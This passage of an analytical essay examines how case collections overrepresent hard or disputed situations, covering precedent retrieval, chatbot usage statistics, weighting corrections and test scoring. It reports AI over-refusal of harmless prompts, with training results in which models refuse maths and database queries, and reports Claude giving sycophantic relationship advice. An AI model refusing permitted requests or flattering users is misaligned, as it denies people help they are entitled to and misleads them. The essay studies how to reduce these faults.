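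*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a later essay by Caputo, objects that the variations explore only facts that experts already consider important. He would rather let members of the public choose principles, have a language model write examples of each principle in use, and ask people which examples fit. But he had warned in 2024 that a model might write mostly typical examples, because models tend to produce likely text. A collection written by a model could then have too few borderline cases, whereas collections built from lawsuits have too few clear ones. Nobody has yet tested Caputo's warning.

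In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) decide a new case by retrieving the past decisions with the most similar wording, whether or not they were hard, and having a person or a language model mark which of them are real precedents. They tested the method on whether to remove Reddit comments in three communities and on how toxic social media posts seemed to two groups of people. In four of the five groups, decisions based on precedents matched the group's own judgments significantly more often than decisions based on written guidelines. The gain was 16 to 23 percentage points when people decided and 21 to 33 when language models did. It appeared only when the final decision had to follow the precedents.

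The contents of a collection matter especially when precedents are retrieved by similarity. A search on a routine comment will usually return a routine precedent if the collection includes routine decisions, but if it holds only difficult ones, the search will return whichever difficult case shares the comment's vocabulary. The person or model can reject a precedent that doesn't fit, but then has no other precedent to use.

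Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, chooses its cases much as the US Supreme Court does. Its charter tells it to look for cases with the greatest potential to guide future decisions and policies. From October 2020 to the end of 2021, users sent it more than a million appeals and it published 20 decisions, 14 of which overturned Meta. Because the Board selects its cases this way, that 70 percent rate doesn't show how often Meta is wrong overall, just as Supreme Court reversals don't show that lower courts are usually mistaken. The Board's purpose is to clarify rules that cover billions of posts, and 20 informative cases are more useful for that than 20 random ones. Since 2023 the Board has also published short summary decisions on some cases in which Meta admitted a mistake as soon as the Board asked about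 the post, so its record includes a few plain errors as well as difficult questions.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, relies partly on contrasting examples. In the first version, from 2024, one user asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting and another, a shop owner, asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The model should refuse the first and help the second, although both want much the same information. A pair like this shows where a line falls with only two short examples. The Model Spec also has a default of assuming the best of users, which covers the many requests that resemble neither example.

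Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that the vast majority of the model's work consists of everyday tasks, such as coding and writing, in which safety, ethics and helpfulness don't conflict. When they do conflict, it mostly asks the model to weigh them against one another. It also lists a few absolute prohibitions, which apply only in flagrant cases and leave unclear ones to judgment, much like Hart's distinction between core and penumbra. Anthropic has more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity. According to its *Claude's new constitution*, these often contain detailed knowledge that the model would otherwise lack.

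For doubtful requests, the constitution suggests that the model imagine everyone who might send the same message and choose the reply that would be best for them as a group. If a thousand people ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, most are probably curious or careful, and the answer is easy to find anyway. Some other requests are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one sender in a million means harm. The model has to judge how much danger is too much and estimate how many senders mean harm. Hard cases can teach it to make that judgment, but the estimate requires knowing something about the people who never appear in those cases.

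## How can a case collection be made to represent routine situations?

The cheapest way to make a collection of hard cases safer to use is to write down how each case got into it. The most expensive way is to find situations that left no record and pay people to judge them. Statistical corrections fall in between, because they need some information about what the collection leaves out but no new cases.

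### Documenting how each case got in

Atari and colleagues expected moral content to be rare in the Facebook posts they labelled, so they drew 3,500 posts at random and another 3,500 from posts whose wording came closest to a dictionary of moral terms. The second group consisted of 700 posts from the top 5 percent for each of five kinds of moral concern. Each top 5 percent held about 5,600 posts, so a post in one of them had roughly a 15 percent chance of selection, compared with 3 percent for the rest. Counting each sampled post from a top 5 percent as about a fifth of a post recovers the proportions in the full set.

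Documentation can also stop people from misreading a test. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *FalseReject* how they built a collection of 16,000 harmless prompts that look dangerous. One language model wrote each prompt, another judged whether it was unsafe, and the researchers kept only prompts that at least one of several other models refused. That filter helps explain why models refuse these prompts much more often than ordinary ones.

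But developers can document only their own choices. A note that a collection holds AITA posts with at least 50 verdicts doesn't show how many people had the same quarrel and never posted.

### Weighting and Heckman's correction

A case collection can be weighted so that each case counts in inverse proportion to its probability of being recorded. In the invented archive of quiet and disputed situations, quiet ones had a 0.1 percent chance of leaving a record and disputed ones a 20 percent chance, so each quiet record should count 1,000 times and each disputed record five times. Averaged over many such archives, the weighted rate of wrongdoing matches the true rate of 3.45 percent.

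Weighting the records to match everyday situations usually won't give an accurate estimate from a single archive. Suppose an archive has ten quiet records and 100 disputed ones, and half of the disputed ones involve wrongdoing. There is about a 90 percent chance that none of the quiet records involves wrongdoing, in which case the weighted estimate of how often wrongdoing occurs is 2.4 percent. If one quiet record does involve wrongdoing, the estimate is 12 percent. By a standard rule of thumb, the 110 weighted records give an estimate about as precise as one from 11 situations drawn at random.

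The weights also have to come from outside the archive. Miller and Sarat's household survey supplies some for American courts. Eight in 1,000 discrimination grievances led to a court filing, so each filing would count 125 times, while a post-divorce filing would count about 2.2 times. This would correct the mix of problems, but not the differences between people who sue over discrimination and the 99 percent who don't, who may have had weaker evidence or more to lose.

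The economist James Heckman devised a correction for that kind of hidden difference in the 1970s. His problem was wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have jobs. Applied to moral cases, the method would work as follows. Let $s$ be a score for how strongly the known circumstances of a situation push it towards being recorded, and let $u$ be a hidden push, such as how bitter the quarrel was. The situation leaves a record if $s + u$ is above zero. Its seriousness is $m(x) + \epsilon$, where $m(x)$ is the average for situations with description $x$ and $\epsilon$ covers everything the description omits. Heckman assumed that $u$ and $\epsilon$ follow bell curves, with standard deviations 1 and $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$. The average seriousness of recorded cases is then

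$$m(x) + \rho\,\sigma\,\frac{\phi(s)}{\Phi(s)} ,$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $s$ and $\Phi(s)$ is the area to its left, which equals the recording probability. The last term is the error that selection introduces. The table shows its size when the correlation is 0.5.

| Recording probability | $\phi(s)/\Phi(s)$ | Overstatement of seriousness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.11 | 0.05σ |
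| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40σ |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.33σ |

To make the correction, a researcher first estimates $s$ from recorded and unrecorded situations together, then calculates the ratio for every recorded case and includes it as an extra variable when estimating how seriousness depends on the description. This requires facts about the unrecorded situations, but not verdicts on them. The method works much better if some circumstance, such as a rise in court fees, affects whether a situation is recorded but not how serious it is. Without such a circumstance, the result depends on the exact shape of the bell curve, which nobody can check for moral quarrels.

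Neither method helps with kinds of situation that are never recorded, such as the $400 request for a holiday flat. There are no such cases to weight, and Heckman's method would only apply whatever relation it found among the overpriced dinners to them.

### Sampling ordinary life

Researchers therefore have to collect the missing kinds of situations, using a procedure that doesn't depend on whether a situation is interesting. Hofmann and colleagues did this by prompting people on their phones at random times, and Holleman had a similar aim when he asked anthropologists to record trouble-less cases.

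Daily diaries are another option, since they can catch small events before people forget them. In *Pragmatic Neuroethics*, Pavarini and Singh (2018) describe a planned study in which 12- to 18-year-olds would get a text message once a day for four days with a link to a short survey. It asks them to describe anything good or bad that they did, or saw others do, in the past 24 hours. The answers would therefore leave out everything a teenager considers neither good nor bad. To sample routine situations, a researcher would have to ask what the person was doing at a set moment and let somebody else decide whether it raised a moral question.

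A random sample includes common kinds of situation in roughly their true proportions, but it is a poor way to find rare ones. A sample of 1,000 cases has only about a 10 percent chance of including a kind that occurs once in 10,000.

### What people ask ChatGPT and Claude

Developers of a chatbot care about the situations that users bring to it, and its conversation logs are the natural place to sample them. These situations differ from everyday life because few people would ask a chatbot about routine matters.

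*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the most direct figure for personal advice. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier found that in about 6 percent of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of those requests, 27 percent concerned health and wellness, 26 percent careers, 12 percent relationships and 11 percent personal finance.

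Ethics, another of the nine categories, was smaller than those four, so it made up at most about 0.7 percent of all conversations. But each conversation went into only one category, so a moral question about a marriage would probably count under relationships.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the main study of ChatGPT, used different categories. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together accounted for nearly 80 percent of conversations. Practical guidance includes tutoring and how-to advice, so it is much broader than Anthropic's "personal guidance" category. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 percent of messages. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, classes 49 percent of messages as "Asking", which covers requests for facts as well as for advice.

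Surveys can give a much higher figure because they count people rather than conversations. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45 percent of 121 participants asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week. This is compatible with a low share of conversations. Someone who has five conversations a day and asks for advice twice a week does so in 2 of 35 conversations, or about 6 percent.

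Counting messages instead of conversations changes the answer again. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that conversations about topics such as health and relationships tend to be longer than those for translation or image creation. If users sought guidance in 6 percent of conversations, and those conversations were twice as long as the rest, they would contain 11 percent of the messages. This is the same size bias as in the survey of lunch tables.

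The mix of uses also varies by country and over time. A study of four countries, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), found that personal use made up 55.0 percent of conversations in Nigeria and 63.7 percent in Brazil. Work made up 18.5 percent in India, compared with 27 percent worldwide in the earlier study, probably because the Indian sample was younger and included more students. According to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), the work-related share of consumer messages fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. Weights taken from one year's logs may therefore be wrong for the next.

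All these figures depend on automatic classifiers, whose errors matter most for rare categories. If Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged 2 percent of the conversations that did not seek guidance, those mistakes would make up about a third of the 6 percent. The studies also leave out most business use. *Clio*, the paper on Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations, excludes business customers, and the OpenAI figures cover only consumer plans.

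### Adding harmless look-alikes to safety training

Over-refusal is the only error for which researchers have added the missing cases and measured the effect. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that a harmful request contains a lot of harmless wording. A model that learns to refuse "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" may also learn to refuse requests that begin "Can you help me" or mention making a video.

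In one study, researchers had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each training request. A request for steps to break into an office filing cabinet and steal documents became one about getting into the cabinet legally and securely. They then trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which refused very little, on harmful requests paired with refusals. One copy was also trained on about 22,000 general harmless requests with helpful answers, and another on 248 of the rewritten requests.

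| | Before safety training | With 22,000 general requests | With 248 look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: general requests | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Refused: school maths problems | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Refused: database queries | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Refused: OR-Bench-Hard, harmless but suspicious | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Answered: harmful requests in SorryBench | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The look-alikes worked far better than a collection of ordinary requests almost 90 times as large, but they had to be close matches. With looser paraphrases that dropped some of the details, refusals of general requests rose from 21 percent to between 55 and 60 percent. The model trained on look-alikes also answered more harmful requests.

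These refusal rates are far higher than those of current commercial models, and the researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. The effect may be a different size in a commercial model, but the two training sets ranked in the same order with a second model, Qwen 2.5, and under two other training methods.

Zhang and colleagues trained models on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 look-alikes of their own. For one version of Llama 3, adding the look-alikes raised the share of useful answers on their own test from 57 to 99 percent, with no loss on tests of harmful requests. On OR-Bench-Hard, which another group built, the share rose only from 45 to 65 percent, so about half of the gain on their own test seems to come from learning the style of their collection.

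*Just Enough Shifts* (2025) tested a method that adjusts a model's internal representations and found that results depended less on where the training prompts came from. The average compliance rate across five tests was 89.7 percent after training on 25 prompts from XSTest and 89.9 percent after training on 25 from OR-Bench-Hard.

Anthropic tried something similar with advice. Its classifier rated Claude as sycophantic in 9 percent of guidance conversations but in 25 percent of those about relationships. The company studied how people push back in such conversations, for instance by giving a lot of one-sided detail, and wrote artificial scenarios for training. In a stress test, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other topics. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scenarios caused this, since much else changed between the models. The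 stress test used conversations in which earlier models had already given in, so its rates don't measure how often the models are sycophantic in ordinary use.

Look-alikes, such as harmless requests that contain alarming words, supply a combination that the training data lacked. They are themselves hard cases, and they don't show a model how common harmless requests are. For moral advice, the equivalent would be situations that involve no conflict but are described in the same words as quarrels, such as missing a brother's wedding because of flu. Xue and colleagues' results suggest that a few hundred of these might help more than thousands of stories about ordinary events such as lunch, but their experiments tested refusals, not moral verdicts.

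### Asking first whether anything is in dispute

A system asked to find a problem in every conversation will overstate how often things go wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns researchers about this kind of error when they use Claude to answer a fixed question about every conversation in a sample. For example, if the question is what attitude a user has towards running, Claude may conclude that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes it, because reading is a stationary activity. The appendix recommends adding an answer option such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to pick out the relevant conversations first.

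An advice system could do the same by checking whether a message describes any disagreement or doubt before it considers who was at fault. It would then give no verdict on the message about soup. A list of forum verdicts presupposes a conflict, and this check removes that assumption.

The filter will make mistakes. Suppose it flags 90 percent of disputed situations and 5 percent of quiet ones. In the population of 9,500 quiet and 500 disputed situations, it would flag 475 quiet and 450 disputed, so slightly more than half of the flagged situations would be quiet. It would also miss about 90 of the 95 quiet wrongs. That may be acceptable in a chatbot whose users haven't asked to be judged, but not in a system meant to detect fraud. Training the filter also requires examples of quiet situations, which somebody still has to collect.

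### Scoring a test for ordinary use

Developers who can't change the training data can at least weight their test results by how often each kind of case occurs in use. Suppose a model errs on 20 percent of disputed cases and 2 percent of routine ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives an error rate of 11 percent. If only 5 percent of cases in actual use are disputed, the real rate is 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 2, or 2.9 percent. Routine cases contribute 1.9 of those 2.9 points. They therefore account for about two thirds of the errors users meet, but only 9 percent of the errors on the test.

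The choice between two models can depend on the same arithmetic. Model B in the table errs on 10 percent of disputed cases and 4 percent of routine ones.

| Share of cases that are disputed | Model A's error rate | Share of A's errors on routine cases | Model B's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.0% | 9% | 7.0% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 29% | 5.2% |
| 5% | 2.9% | 66% | 4.3% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 91% | 4.1% |

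Model B scores much better on the balanced test but makes more mistakes in use whenever fewer than one case in six is disputed. If developers report the error rates for disputed and routine cases separately, users can work out the overall error rate for their own mix of cases.

The balanced test also has too few routine cases to measure the routine error rate precisely. With 200 routine cases, model A would make about four mistakes, and its true error rate on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 5 percent. For a fixed number of cases, a test estimates the error rate in ordinary use most accurately when about 87 percent of them are routine.

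It can make sense to weight some mistakes more heavily than others. If an error about a disputed case does ten times as much harm as an error about a routine one, disputed cases would account for 84 percent of the harm from model A, even though they make up only 5 percent of its use. A developer who cares mostly about those errors has good reason to fill a test with hard cases, as long as nobody treats the score as the error rate in use.

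### Who supplies the verdicts

Routine situations come without verdicts, and judging them is slow because so few contain anything to judge. Assistants coding recorded conversations for Atari and colleagues read snippets more than 150,000 times to find about 2,400 with moral content, or one for every 64 readings.

The people who judge the cases also make mistakes. Atari and colleagues' measure of agreement implies that any two assistants disagreed about roughly one snippet in ten, although only about one in twenty was finally counted as moral. Because wrongdoing is rare in routine situations, even a much lower error rate could mean that most of the people condemned are innocent, as in the earlier calculation about models' verdicts. A model trained on such verdicts would learn these mistakes. Having a second person judge only the condemned cases would remove most of them with little extra work,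 provided the two people don't tend to make the same mistakes.

Another problem with chatbot logs is that they are private. In early 2026 Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of Claude conversations. The researchers received counts and written summaries of groups of conversations, but never the conversations themselves. The tool used for the studies drops any group that contains too few conversations or accounts, and after a privacy review the company decided to raise that minimum substantially. This protection is sensible, but situations too rare to reach the minimum have no chance of being recorded.

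Outsiders can therefore learn roughly how often people ask about a topic without obtaining any cases. Anthropic notes that the alternative, public collections of chatbot conversations, tends to overrepresent casual use. A developer could write new cases to match the published proportions, but the cases would match only on the features that somebody counted. A set in which 12 percent of guidance requests concern relationships could still contain far more quarrels than real users describe.
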